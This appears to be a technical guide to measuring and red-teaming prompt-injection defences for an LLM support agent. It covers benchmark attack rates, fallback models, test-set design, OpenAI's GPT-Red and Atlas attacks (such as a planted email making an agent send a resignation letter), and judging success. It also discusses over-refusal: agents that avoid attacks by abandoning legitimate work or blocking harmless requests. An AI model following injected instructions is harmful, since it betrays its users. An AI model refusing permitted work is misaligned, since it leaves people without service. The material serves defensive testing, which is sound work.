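Benchmarks change, and a model's score can change with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported 2.0% for Opus 5 at 15 attempts, from an earlier version of the same benchmark. By September the figure for Opus 5 was 4.8%. Anthropic's results then covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the tests included its practice of sending some requests to an older model. A customer who compared the earlier figure for Opus 5 with the September figure for Fable 5.1 would see the rate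 halve, from 2.0% to 1.0%, but the September figures for both models show a drop of almost four fifths, from 4.8% to 1.0%.

Anthropic also reports three tests with and without extra safeguards. The safeguards include probes, which inspect what a tool returns and flag anything that looks like a hidden instruction before the model acts on it. In the browser test, the safeguarded version also had a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) to block dangerous actions. The attacker had 200 attempts per goal in the coding and computer-use tests and 10 in the browser test. Each cell gives the ASR per attempt, followed by the number of goals the attacker reached at least once.

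| Test | Model | Without these safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Fable 5.1 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Coding | Opus 5 | 90.93%, 40 of 40 | 18.21%, 40 of 40 |
| Coding | Sonnet 5 | 19.47%, 36 of 40 | 15.76%, 35 of 40 |
| Computer use | Fable 5.1 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.18%, 1 of 14 | 0.18%, 1 of 14 |
| Computer use | Sonnet 5 | 2.25%, 4 of 14 | 1.46%, 4 of 14 |
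| Browser | Fable 5.1 | 2.64%, 10 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |
| Browser | Opus 5 | 2.09%, 7 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |
| Browser | Sonnet 5 | 0.28%, 2 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |

The coding rates are high because Gray Swan had trained an automated attacker on the same 40 scenarios later used to test it. An earlier version of the attacker, also trained on those scenarios, succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5, while the stronger version succeeded in 90.93%. Anthropic considers these conditions much easier for the attacker than real ones, since a real attacker usually doesn't know the target system and risks detection with every attempt. It therefore uses the result as a stress test, which doesn't predict how often real attacks would succeed.

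Two models can rank differently depending on whether failures are counted by attempt or by goal. In the computer-use test, Fable 5.1 had two failures in 2,800 attempts and Opus 5 had five, so Fable 5.1 did better by attempt. Opus 5 did better by goal, because its failures all involved the same goal while Fable 5.1's involved two. Differences this small are well within what chance could produce, but the same reversal could happen with larger numbers, and a supplier that chose its metric after seeing the results could pick the more flattering one.

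The last column of the browser test is all zeros, which is impressive, but the attacks had been developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, and then reused. In the *BrowseSafe++* tests described earlier, adapted attacks succeeded on nearly a third of tasks against Sonnet 5. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different browsing software and different tasks. But a buyer who had seen only Anthropic's result would underestimate what a persistent attacker can do.

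Injection resistance has nevertheless improved quickly. VentureBeat reported that when Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, operated a graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. By the 200th attempt, 78.6% had succeeded, or 57.1% with safeguards. In Anthropic's September test of computer use, which also allowed 200 attempts per goal, the attacker reached one goal in 14 against Opus 5. The scenarios and the attacker may have changed between the tests, but probably not enough to explain such a large drop.

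Newer models have continued the trend, with one exception that matters to support teams. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released on September 22, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. According to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), the weak point is text that users paste in themselves. If an employee of the mail-order company pastes in a customer's letter that contains an injection, the agent could be exposed to this weakness, and a test that hides injections only in web pages and tool results would miss it. Pogorelec's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports a large improvement for the cheaper Haiku 5.5. Fable 5.2 replaced Fable 5.1 on November 9, so a company that has switched can't assume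 that the September figures still apply.

Resistance to injections also doesn't imply resistance to jailbreaks. Fable 5.1 did better than Fable 5 on all of Anthropic's injection tests, though only slightly against the older coding attacker. But Franco's jailbreaks succeeded more often against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5, perhaps partly because of the newer attacker. A team that combined the two kinds of attack into one ASR could see no change even if the success rate of each had changed a lot.

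### What low attack success can cost

An agent that refuses every request would have an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, but nobody would ship it. A milder version of this problem can easily go unnoticed. If a team adds a filter that lowers the ASR but also blocks legitimate customer emails, the red-team report won't show the blocked emails.

A team needs to measure **task completion** both with and without an attack. Suppose a customer claims a refund for a broken lamp and forwards a delivery notice containing hidden instructions to pay a fraudster. The agent might ignore the instructions and refund the customer, follow them and pay the fraudster, or stop work and pay nobody. Attack success rate (ASR) counts both the first and last outcomes as failed attacks, although the customer is much better off with the first. If the agent completes 92% of ordinary requests but only 60% of those containing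 an attack (invented figures), it is stopping many attacks by abandoning the customer's job. That also gives anyone who can insert text into an email a way to block other people's claims.

The test set for wrongful refusals should include awkward but honest requests as well as typical ones. A customer who writes "please ignore my previous email, the lamp works after all" uses the same words as a classic prompt injection, and a crude filter will block her message.

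**Delay and cost.** An average hides slow cases, so a team should track the median delay and the delay that the slowest 5% of cases exceed. Each additional check by another model adds delay and cost. Customers can sometimes buy speed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times faster at twice the normal price. Cost per completed case is more informative than cost per email. If the agent spends €0.20 on each email and completes 80% of cases, a completed case costs €0.25. A filter that lowers completion to 70% raises that to €0.29, even if the filter is free.

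Safety and helpfulness often trade off. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model in Anthropic's comparison but refused malicious requests least often.

Safety and helpfulness don't always conflict, though. For the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic gave its models 61 malicious and 61 legitimate security-related requests, each 10 times, in its coding product. Opus 5 refused 83.6% of the malicious requests and carried out 99.7% of the legitimate ones. Sonnet 5 refused 90.7% and carried out 96.9%. Mythos 5 also refused 90.7% but carried out 99.0%. On this test, replacing Opus 5 with Sonnet 5 would increase safety but reduce helpfulness, while replacing Sonnet 5 with Mythos 5 would increase helpfulness without reducing safety.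 A team that tracked only refusals of malicious requests would see no difference between Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5.

### Pricing a stricter filter

Suppose the invented company has grown to 100,000 legitimate requests a month and is considering a stricter mail filter. In tests, the filter cuts the ASR per attempt from 1.2% to 0.6% but raises wrongful refusals from 2% to 5%. The company guesses it receives 500 attacks a month.

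| Per month (invented) | Current filter | Stricter filter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, out of 500 | 6 | 3 | 3 fewer |
| Wrongful refusals, out of 100,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 more |

The company could truthfully say that it had halved its attack success rate, but it would also be turning away 1,000 more honest requests for each attack it prevented, because honest requests are so much more common than attacks.

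Whether the filter is worthwhile depends on severity, meaning how much harm a successful attack does. Each month the filter prevents 3 successful attacks and adds 3,000 wrongful refusals, so it pays for itself only if an attack costs more than 1,000 times as much as a refusal. Suppose an employee has to sort out every wrongful refusal, which takes €4 of working time. The extra refusals then cost €12,000 a month. If a successful attack yields one refund of at most €100, the filter saves at most €300 a month, and the company should leave it off.

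If one successful attack could instead expose thousands of customers' home addresses, it might cost far more than €4,000, and the same filter would be cheap by comparison. The company could use the stricter filter only when the agent is about to look up personal data, and rely on the payment limit for refunds.

A team should therefore report the ASR separately for each level of severity. Twelve small refunds and two leaked address lists would still count as 14 successes in 1,200 attempts. When Anthropic manually checked the successful attacks in its browser test, all of them were in low-severity scenarios, which is more reassuring than the percentage alone.

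The 500 attacks is the least certain number in this calculation, because a company can't count the attacks in its real traffic. If there were 5,000, the filter would prevent 30 successes, and the number of wrongful refusals per prevented success would fall to 100. The ASR of 0.6% may also rise once attackers learn how to get past the new filter, while the refusals will continue. Before buying the filter, the company should repeat the calculation with a high and a low guess for the number of attacks and see whether the answer changes.

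### Anthropic's fallback to an older model

Anthropic had to make this kind of trade-off with its Fable models. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is available to everyone, while only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos. Classifiers check requests to Fable for dangerous uses in cybersecurity and biology. When the cybersecurity classifier flags a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, may answer instead, which is called a fallback.

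The classifiers also catch harmless requests, partly by design. Anthropic describes a "safety margin", a band of harmless and low-risk requests that it blocks to be surer of catching the harmful ones. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic chose a stricter filter here too, but with a different idea of severity, because it was worried about biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. A company with those worries may reasonably accept many wrongful interventions for each harmful request it stops.

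**Effect on quality.** In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) recounts that users in July thought Fable 5 had become less capable. An outside tester found that the model hadn't changed and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic later published a direct comparison of Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of 66 tasks in fields such as physics simulation and formal proofs. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 55.8%. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so chance could account for some of the gap, but Anthropic attributes the gap to its safeguards.

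As paddo points out, none of those tasks concerned cybersecurity, so wrongful interventions caused the lost points. Anthropic added that the test used an earlier, less precise version of the safeguards. By Anthropic's count, the cybersecurity safeguards that shipped with Fable 5.1 wrongly block 60% fewer requests than before. Users of the released model may therefore lose less performance than the benchmark suggests.

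A benchmark score for such a system also depends on how the tester handles a fallback. On two other benchmarks, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a zero for every task on which the safeguards intervened. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that some outside testers tried to measure Fable 5 on its own, while others measured what a customer would get. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, chose the second approach and recorded a fallback on roughly 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Measuring the model alone makes sense when studying the model, but a company that monitors its own product needs to measure what its customers get.

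**Effect on attacks.** The system card also records which model was answering when an injection succeeded. This table covers Fable 5.1 without the extra safeguards against injection:

| Test | Share answered by an older model | Where the attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 23% | 1 success in 1,653 fallback runs, 4 in 5,471 direct runs |
| Coding, older attacker | 95% | 9.77% of fallback answers, none of 369 direct answers |
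| Coding, stronger attacker | about 64% | All successes on fallback, none in 2,826 direct answers |
| Computer use | 10% | 1 of 2 successes on fallback |
| Browser | 16% | 21 of 29 successes on fallback |

In the coding tests, every successful attack attributed to "Fable 5.1" actually succeeded against an older model. In the browser test, older models answered about a sixth of the attempts but accounted for nearly three quarters of the successful attacks, and Opus 4.8 alone accounted for 20 of the 29. The classifiers flag requests that look dangerous, and paddo concludes that they send the riskiest traffic to the least robust model.

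That conclusion is probably right for those tests, but the evidence has two gaps. Fable 5.1 itself answered only the requests that the classifier considered harmless, and these may have been easier to resist. Zero successful attacks in 2,826 answers therefore doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have withstood the attacks that went to Opus 4.8. Gray Swan also trained the coding attacker against earlier Claude models, which may have prepared it especially well for Opus 4.8. On the Gray Swan benchmark, where the attacks are fixed, the success rates were nearly the same whichever model answered.

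The fallback can also affect safety in ordinary use. In a passage that paddo quotes, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 with fallbacks measures slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the older models answer some requests that Mythos would have refused. These results don't show that the fallback was a mistake, because its purpose is to keep dangerous knowledge from people who would misuse it, and the injection tests don't measure that. But a safeguard against one kind of harm made another kind easier, and Anthropic could see this only because it had tested the whole system and recorded which model gave each answer.

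The support agent would rarely trigger a cybersecurity classifier. Fewer than 10% of the tool-use runs in the Gray Swan benchmark fell back to an older model, compared with roughly half of the coding runs. A small company is more likely to build its own fallback, such as sending email to a cheaper model when the main one is overloaded. The red team then has to attack the cheaper model as well, because a fraudster can reach it by waiting until the main model is overloaded.

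### Metrics to track

| Metric | How to calculate it | Why it is on the list |
|---|---|---|
| ASR per attempt | Successful attempts ÷ all attempts, with jailbreaks and injections counted separately | Describes attackers who try once |
| ASR at 10 attempts | Goals reached at least once in 10 attempts ÷ all goals | Describes attackers who keep trying |
| ASR by severity | Both rates above, for each level of harm | Separates a €40 refund from a leaked address list |
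| Task completion, no attack | Ordinary requests finished correctly ÷ ordinary requests | Measures whether the agent does its job |
| Task completion, attack present | Requests finished correctly despite hidden instructions ÷ requests containing them | Exposes an agent that stays safe by stopping work |
| Wrongful refusals | Legitimate requests declined or blocked ÷ legitimate requests | Shows the price of stricter safeguards |
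| Fallback rate | Requests answered by a substitute model ÷ all requests, with a separate ASR for each model | Locates attacks that succeed through the substitute |
| Delay | Median, and the time that the slowest 5% of cases exceed | Reveals slow safeguards |
| Cost per completed case | Total spending ÷ cases finished correctly | Includes the money spent on failed cases |

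## Building the tests that are repeated and setting their schedule

These metrics can show a trend only if the red team can repeat the test behind them. To build such a test, the team first lists what an attacker could gain from this particular system. An attacker could use the invented support agent to get money, through refunds or free replacements, or information, such as another customer's address. They could also have it send a convincing email from the company's own address. Somebody with a grudge might only want to stop it from answering customers.

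### From possible gains to a set of tests

The red team turns each possible gain into goals that somebody can check. For example, "Get a second €40 refund for the same order" works because the payment records show whether it happened, while "Get an improper refund" is too vague.

Each goal also needs a note of what the attacker controls. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes training an automated attacker on scenarios that each specify what it may alter, such as the body of an email, and what counts as success. The technical paper on the same system, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), explains that without such limits an attacker model can score successes by editing things no outsider could reach. OpenAI rejects such attacks automatically. A refund fraudster can write an email but can't edit the order database, so the support team shouldn't count a success that depended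 on a doctored order.

Test attacks can come from fraudulent emails the company has received, published collections, the red team's own ideas and attacker models. A checklist of techniques helps the team include attacks it might not think of. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) uses one with six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. The classes cover how an injection is written, its apparent source, its apparent authority, the reasons it gives, the situation it describes and the form of reply it requests. The paper reports that the usual public tests for agents cover only two to four of the six classes.

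The team then adds harmless requests that resemble the attacks. If one attack tries to redirect a refund to a fraudster's account, the matching harmless request might come from a customer whose card has expired and who wants the refund on her new one. Without these requests, a fix that harms ordinary use can look like a success. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to resist injections by imitating correct behaviour. The share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 40% to about 16%.

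### The run record

The record of each run should cover everything that could differ the next time.

| What to record | Details that are easy to lose |
|---|---|
| Model | The dated version, the provider, and any substitute model that may answer instead |
| Instructions | The full system prompt |
| Tools and data | What the agent could do, and which customers and orders were in the test database |
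| Safeguards | Which filters and limits were on, and their settings |
| Sampling settings | How randomly the model picks its words, and how much reasoning it may do |
| Attacks | The exact texts, their order and the number of attempts |
| Attacker model | Its version and instructions, how many tries it had, and what it could see after each |
| Judge | The version and instructions of a judge model, or the rules that human judges applied |
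| Results | Every full transcript, including the tool calls |

The team can use the transcripts to rescore old runs when it changes its judge. Promptfoo's *Detecting Model Drift with Red Teaming*, documentation for a widely available testing tool, recommends keeping the test configuration under version control alongside the product's code, so that people review any change to it.

Even large developers get test settings wrong. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on September 3, 2026, and 19 days later corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a health benchmark, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. OpenAI also warns in the card that its scores are generally not comparable with those in earlier system cards, because the policies, graders and datasets have changed.

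### Why one set of attacks isn't enough

A frozen set is a collection of attacks that the team keeps unchanged to compare runs. The invented company's set has ten stored emails for each of the 120 goals. If the attack success rate (ASR) on this set rises while the judge and settings stay the same, either the agent has changed or the rise is due to chance. If the attacks were newly generated, they could also explain the rise. According to Promptfoo, regenerating the tests can hide a real change or create the appearance of one.

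A fixed set of test attacks becomes less useful as developers train and patch systems against those attacks. OpenAI has retired two of its prompt-injection tests because recent models pass nearly everything in them. Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 with attacks that people had written for a 2025 competition, and none truly succeeded. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same scenarios, some succeeded, but in fewer than 4% of attempts.

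The way a team picks its frozen attacks can also make an agent appear to improve when it hasn't. Suppose the red team tries 5,000 emails once each in April and keeps only those that worked. Some of them worked by luck, so fewer would work in May even against an identical agent. The team should run the finished set again on the April agent and use that second result as its baseline. It should also keep plenty of attacks that failed, because some may work on a new model.

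OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks has a related problem. Attacker models wrote the prompts to beat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to score badly. To test whether Astra's resistance extends beyond the attacks used in its training, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data. A small company can do something similar by holding back some techniques from the people who write its filters. It should hold back whole techniques, because if it splits similar emails at random, the filter writers will have seen near-copies of the test.

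The fresh set contains attacks newly made or adapted for each run. It keeps pace with current attackers, and adapted attacks usually succeed far more often than old ones. But if its ASR rises from May to June, the agent may have become weaker or the attacks may have become better. The team can separate the two by keeping the May version of the agent and attacking both versions in June. In this invented example, the fresh set has 30 goals with 10 attempts each:

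| June results (invented) | May agent | June agent |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen set | 14 of 1,200 (1.2%) | 3 of 1,200 (0.3%) |
| Fresh set, made with June's attacker | 30 of 300 (10%) | 15 of 300 (5%) |

The table suggests that the agent improved. The ASR fell by more than three quarters on the frozen set and by half on the fresh set, so part of the improvement probably applies only to attacks that the team already knew about. Suppose the team had made the fresh set in May with an older attacker, and 9 of 300 attempts (3%) had succeeded. The fresh ASR would then have risen from 3% to 5% because the attacker improved more than the agent, and the team might have concluded that the agent had become weaker.

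The report should give both rates with their counts and never pool the sets. The pooled ASR for June would be 18 of 1,500, or 1.2%, and it would rise if the team merely wrote more fresh attacks.

For adapted attacks, the team should run the same attacker with the same number of tries against each version. If the team develops attacks against the June agent and only replays them on the May agent, the May agent will look more resistant than it is. Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine models and found that attacks developed for one often failed against another.

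Anthropic used the same adaptive attacker throughout when it tested its Chrome browser extension around the release of Opus 4.5. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment against four models, each tested with no safeguards, with the old safeguards and with the new ones. For Opus 4.5, the attack success rate was 8.0% without safeguards, 7.6% with the old ones and 1.4% with the new ones. Because the attacker and the model stayed the same, Anthropic could see that the old safeguards had contributed little.

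If the provider has withdrawn the May model, only the frozen set supports a direct comparison. When that set no longer produces any successes, the team should build a replacement and run both sets once on the same agent, so the new series has a known starting point. OpenAI did this for some of its alignment tests, adding Astra's results on the updated versions to the system card. A small part of the old set is worth keeping permanently, since old weaknesses can return.

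### Thousands of copies of the same attack

A red team can seem very productive while mostly repeating itself. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026), an article on the news site Help Net Security, reports on experiments by He and colleagues in which agents retrained on a larger set of successful attacks were easier to hijack than agents retrained on a smaller one.

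The researchers ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on the same 560 practice tasks. Both tools train an attacker model by reinforcement learning, which rewards it whenever an injection works. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers retrained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection, then attacked both copies with three methods that were not used in training either copy.

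They repeated this with Llama-3.1-8B and with two retraining methods, one that rewards good outcomes and one that has the model imitate correct behaviour. They also built an attack tool, PIPETTE-Red, which earns an extra reward when a working attack uses a new technique. The table shows how many of the 40 test tasks were hijacked by the most successful of the three unseen methods.

| Retrained model | On RL-Hammer's attacks | On PISmith's attacks | On PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
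|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewards | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection did worse in three of the four comparisons, but only the first gap is large. The others amount to one or two tasks, which could easily be chance. The PIPETTE-Red results are stronger evidence that a large collection isn't harmful in itself. Its collection was the largest (8,299 injections for Qwen3-4B), and the models trained on it were the hardest to hijack in every row. Variety seems to matter more than size, though He and colleagues don't call a lack of variety the only cause, since the tools also differed in how they sampled attacks.

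Damianakis and Psounis cite a separate study with a similar result. After a batch of generated attacks that clustered around two templates was added to the training set, the success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

Attack tools repeat themselves because a successful trick earns the same reward whether it is new or old. PISmith and RL-Hammer both include measures to encourage variety, but these are based on wording. The RL-Hammer paper reports that its attacker could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

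A team can remove the simplest duplicates by replacing names, amounts and addresses with placeholders, then deleting texts that are identical or nearly identical. This misses attacks that use the same trick in different words. To catch these, He and colleagues have a language model explain how each successful injection diverts the agent, leaving out the details of the task. Software then reduces thousands of explanations to a short list of recurring techniques. One technique is to tell the agent that its current task is finished and then give it a new one. Another is to disguise the command as an item on a to-do list.

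A grading model rates each new injection from 1 to 5 on how completely the listed techniques explain it, and a low rating suggests that the injection uses a new technique. Nobody has checked these ratings against human judgements, so a team that copies the method should have a person read a sample.

Duplicates distort tests as well as training sets. Suppose 900 of the support agent's 1,200 frozen emails used the same technique, claiming that the agent's task was finished, and every technique worked equally often. A single filter rule against that claim could cut the ASR by three quarters and leave every other technique working. The company should spread the ten emails for each goal over several techniques, for example five techniques with two wordings each. It can then report "14 successful attempts, on 6 goals, using 2 of the 20 techniques tried" (invented numbers), which is far more useful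 to the people fixing the agent than an ASR of 1.2%.

Damianakis and Psounis call the share of techniques with at least one success "technique coverage", and they cite two results from other research that show what ASR alone can miss. In the first, a search that kept refining what already worked had a higher ASR than one that kept trying new things (45.5% against 40.0%) but found fewer distinct vulnerabilities (24 against 81). In the second, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios but only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique, so the general attacker had evidently not made full use of that technique. Coverage figures depend on the list of techniques, though, and the typical hand-written injection combines three, so people may label the same attack differently.

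### OpenAI's loop for its Atlas browser

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a system for producing new attacks and fixing the weaknesses they reveal. Atlas was a web browser with an agent that could click, type and read the user's email. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model to hijack the agent. The attacker could send a draft attack to a simulator, which returned a full record of what the agent would have done, including its private reasoning. The attacker then revised the draft and tried again. This gave it an advantage over outside attackers, who can't see that reasoning.

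In one attack, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the planted email and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead. OpenAI says its attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports.

OpenAI retrained the agent on the attacks it was failing to resist and released the new version to all Atlas users. It used records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring, the agent's safety instructions and other safeguards. It also planned to feed techniques seen in real attacks into the same process. But OpenAI expected attackers to keep adapting and wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The announcement gave no success rates from before or after the update, so readers couldn't tell how much it had helped.

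The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI would close Atlas on August 9 and move its agent into the ChatGPT desktop app. Two days before the closing date, Zahn (2026) reported in *Claude, Gemini, Comet* that a single well-designed email had hijacked five AI browsers, including Atlas, even after eight months of this work on it.

The method remained in use after the browser, and Wallace and colleagues describe its later form. In early experiments with a single defending model, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training it against many defenders at once produced more variety, because different models have different weaknesses. OpenAI used the weaker half of a group of GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and the stronger half to test it. It also kept some scenarios out of training, including all software work by agents.

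GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in these held-out tests. By contrast, OpenAI reported a failure rate of only 0.05% for GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in the user's own messages. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) also noted that attacks arriving through tools and outside content succeeded more often. Those figures are the first ones to check for an email agent, though OpenAI chose the held-out attacks partly for their strength. OpenAI reported that by September, resistance to such indirect attacks had risen from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra on a different internal test.

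OpenAI also tested whether GPT-5.6 had simply become more cautious and found no loss of ordinary capability. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red was trained less on images, long conversations and jailbreaks.

The mail-order company can't retrain a model it rents, but it can run the rest of the loop. When a new attack succeeds, the company can tighten a permission, change the system prompt or add a filter, then test the fix with attacks that the person who wrote the fix has never seen.

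### When to run which tests

Srivastava and colleagues argue that red teaming has to be cyclical, especially when an application's structure changes. Promptfoo suggests running existing tests daily and generating new ones weekly or monthly. A small company could start with this schedule (the sizes are invented):

| Occasion | What to run |
|---|---|
| Every change to the system prompt, tools, filters or data sources | Small set: 60 frozen attacks and 50 harmless look-alikes |
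| Every night, even if nothing has changed | The same small set, to catch changes on the provider's side |
| Before a new model or a major new tool goes live | Full frozen set, fresh set and all look-alikes, on the old and new versions |
| Every month | Full frozen set, fresh set and all look-alikes |
| When somebody publishes a new attack | 100 attempts with that attack, adapted to the ten most harmful goals |

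The small set can detect only large failures, such as a filter that somebody switched off by accident, and is poor at catching a gradual decline. If 1.2% of attacks succeed and attempts are independent, 60 attempts will produce no success about half the time. If a careless edit raises the ASR to 10%, the same 60 attempts will almost certainly produce at least one. The set should include attacks that worked in the past, at least one for each serious goal, because those are the most likely to work again.

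The monthly interval is a judgement, and a company that changes its agent every week may need a shorter one. Quarterly testing, the minimum that some certificates require, is too slow for some new attacks. An early version of GPT-Red found that text imitating a model's own reasoning could pass for that reasoning. According to OpenAI, such attacks succeeded up to 95% of the time or more against GPT-5.1 and now succeed less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6. A company still renting the older model would want to learn about the weakness within days. After an extra run to test for the new attack, the team can add it to the next version of its frozen set.

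### Cost, and whether to attack the live system

Replaying stored attacks is cheap. At the invented price of €0.20 per email, the 1,200 monthly attempts cost €240, plus the cost of judging them. Adaptive attacks cost much more because the attacker may need many tries for each success. The searches that He and colleagues used for testing made up to 250 attempts per task. With that limit, attacking all 120 goals would take up to 30,000 attempts and cost up to €6,000. The company could instead run these searches on only its 12 most harmful goals before each major release, for up to €600.

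Creating the attacks also costs money, and the amount depends on the method. Damianakis and Psounis report that their attacker uses 0.6 seconds of graphics-processor time per attempt, counting any training time, compared with 2.9 to 14.5 seconds for three rivals. Their attacker needs no training because it works through the list of techniques and revises the attempts that fail. For a small company, though, the largest expense is probably the time people spend writing goals and reading transcripts.

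Most attempts should target a copy of the system with invented customers and a refund tool that moves no money, so that no real customer can be harmed. The team can reset the copy after each attempt so that one success doesn't affect the next. But the copy may differ from the live system. It may lack the mail filter, or its database may be so tidy that the agent never encounters a confusing order. Promptfoo advises always using the same environment for comparisons, since a difference between the copy and the live system can look like drift.

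Testers should still run a few attacks on the live system to check that the copy is a fair substitute. OpenAI did this with an agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red practised on a close simulation and then attacked the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. All three attacks had worked in the simulation first, which is good evidence that it was realistic.

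The mail-order company could send its live agent 20 attacks after each major release, using accounts it owns and with refunds going only to its own bank account. It should tell the accountants beforehand and label the emails in its logs so nobody later counts them as real fraud. If an attack fails on the copy but works on the live agent, the team should find and correct the difference before trusting the copy's other results.

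## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

A monthly run against the hypothetical support agent produces 1,200 transcripts, and a judge has to decide in which of them the attack succeeded. There are five ways to do this, and most teams will need more than one.

| Method | Suits | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the resulting state | Actions, such as a payment | Writing a check for each goal, then almost nothing | Misses near-successes and harm that lies only in words |
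| Matching text | Known strings, such as a planted address | Almost nothing | Misses rewordings and counts harmless mentions |
| One model as judge | Harmful or misleading text | A small fee per attempt | Makes different errors on different systems, and may change without notice |
| Several models voting | Borderline text | Several fees per attempt | Keeps any mistake that the models share |
| Human review | Disputed cases, and checks on the other judges | Minutes of work per transcript | Too slow for every attempt, and people disagree |

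### Judging actions

When an attacker wants the agent to take an action, the best evidence of whether the attack succeeded is the state of the system afterwards. AgentDojo, the set of simulated workplaces that CAISI used in its hijacking tests, relies on this evidence. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), small programs check after each attempt whether, for example, an email was sent or money moved. For the support agent, a program can check the test copy's payment records for a second €40 refund on the same order.

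The program has to check for the specific result the attacker wanted. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute over a damaged item in which the order record allows a refund of $899.99 but the buyer's evidence puts the amount at $1,074.99. A program that checks only whether the agent issued a refund would miss the attack, because the buyer was due a refund anyway. It has to compare the refund amount with the order record.

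An exact check can also be too strict. *AgentArmor* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who wants a copy of every unread email. AgentDojo records the attack as a failure if a single email is missing, even though the attacker has copied all the others. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that four of the five benchmarks it examined rely mainly on exact criteria, and argues that these miss many attacks that succeed in substance. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) used a looser rule in one test, counting any working call to the tool the attacker wanted as a success, whatever details the model filled in.

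The support team should record both whether the agent tried to obey the attacker and whether the attack worked. Suppose a hidden instruction tells the agent to send €400 to a fraudster. The agent tries to obey by calling the refund tool, but the €100 limit blocks the payment. A team that looks only at the payment records won't notice that the limit was the only thing protecting the money.

### Judging text

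Some harm, such as an abusive reply or a false promise to a customer, leaves no trace in a database. Searching the agent's replies for specific text works if the team knows exactly what to look for. For example, the team can add an invented customer with an unusual address to the test database, then search the replies for that address.

Keyword matching is a poor way to decide whether a model complied with a harmful request. A reply can begin with an apology and then give full instructions, or begin with "Sure" and contain nothing useful. In *TRAP* (2026), a keyword judge counted more attacks as successful than judges using a written rubric did, because it didn't check whether the reply achieved the attacker's goal.

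A model can read the whole reply and apply such a rubric. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI tested jailbreaks for weapons and cyberattacks. Their judge, GPT-5.4-mini, scored each reply on how far it complied, whether it addressed the attacker's goal, and how many it contained of the harmful details listed for that request. A jailbreak counted as successful only if all three scores passed a threshold.

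When the target is an agent, the judge also needs to see the tool calls. *LivePI* (2026) supplies them along with any evidence from automatic checks, and instructs the judge not to count an attack as successful just because the injected text appears in an email or tool output. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues narrow the task further by having a program extract the relevant field, such as the body of an email, and asking the model one yes-or-no question about it. Human reviewers agreed with 97.2% of the benchmark's automatic scores, some of which needed no model.

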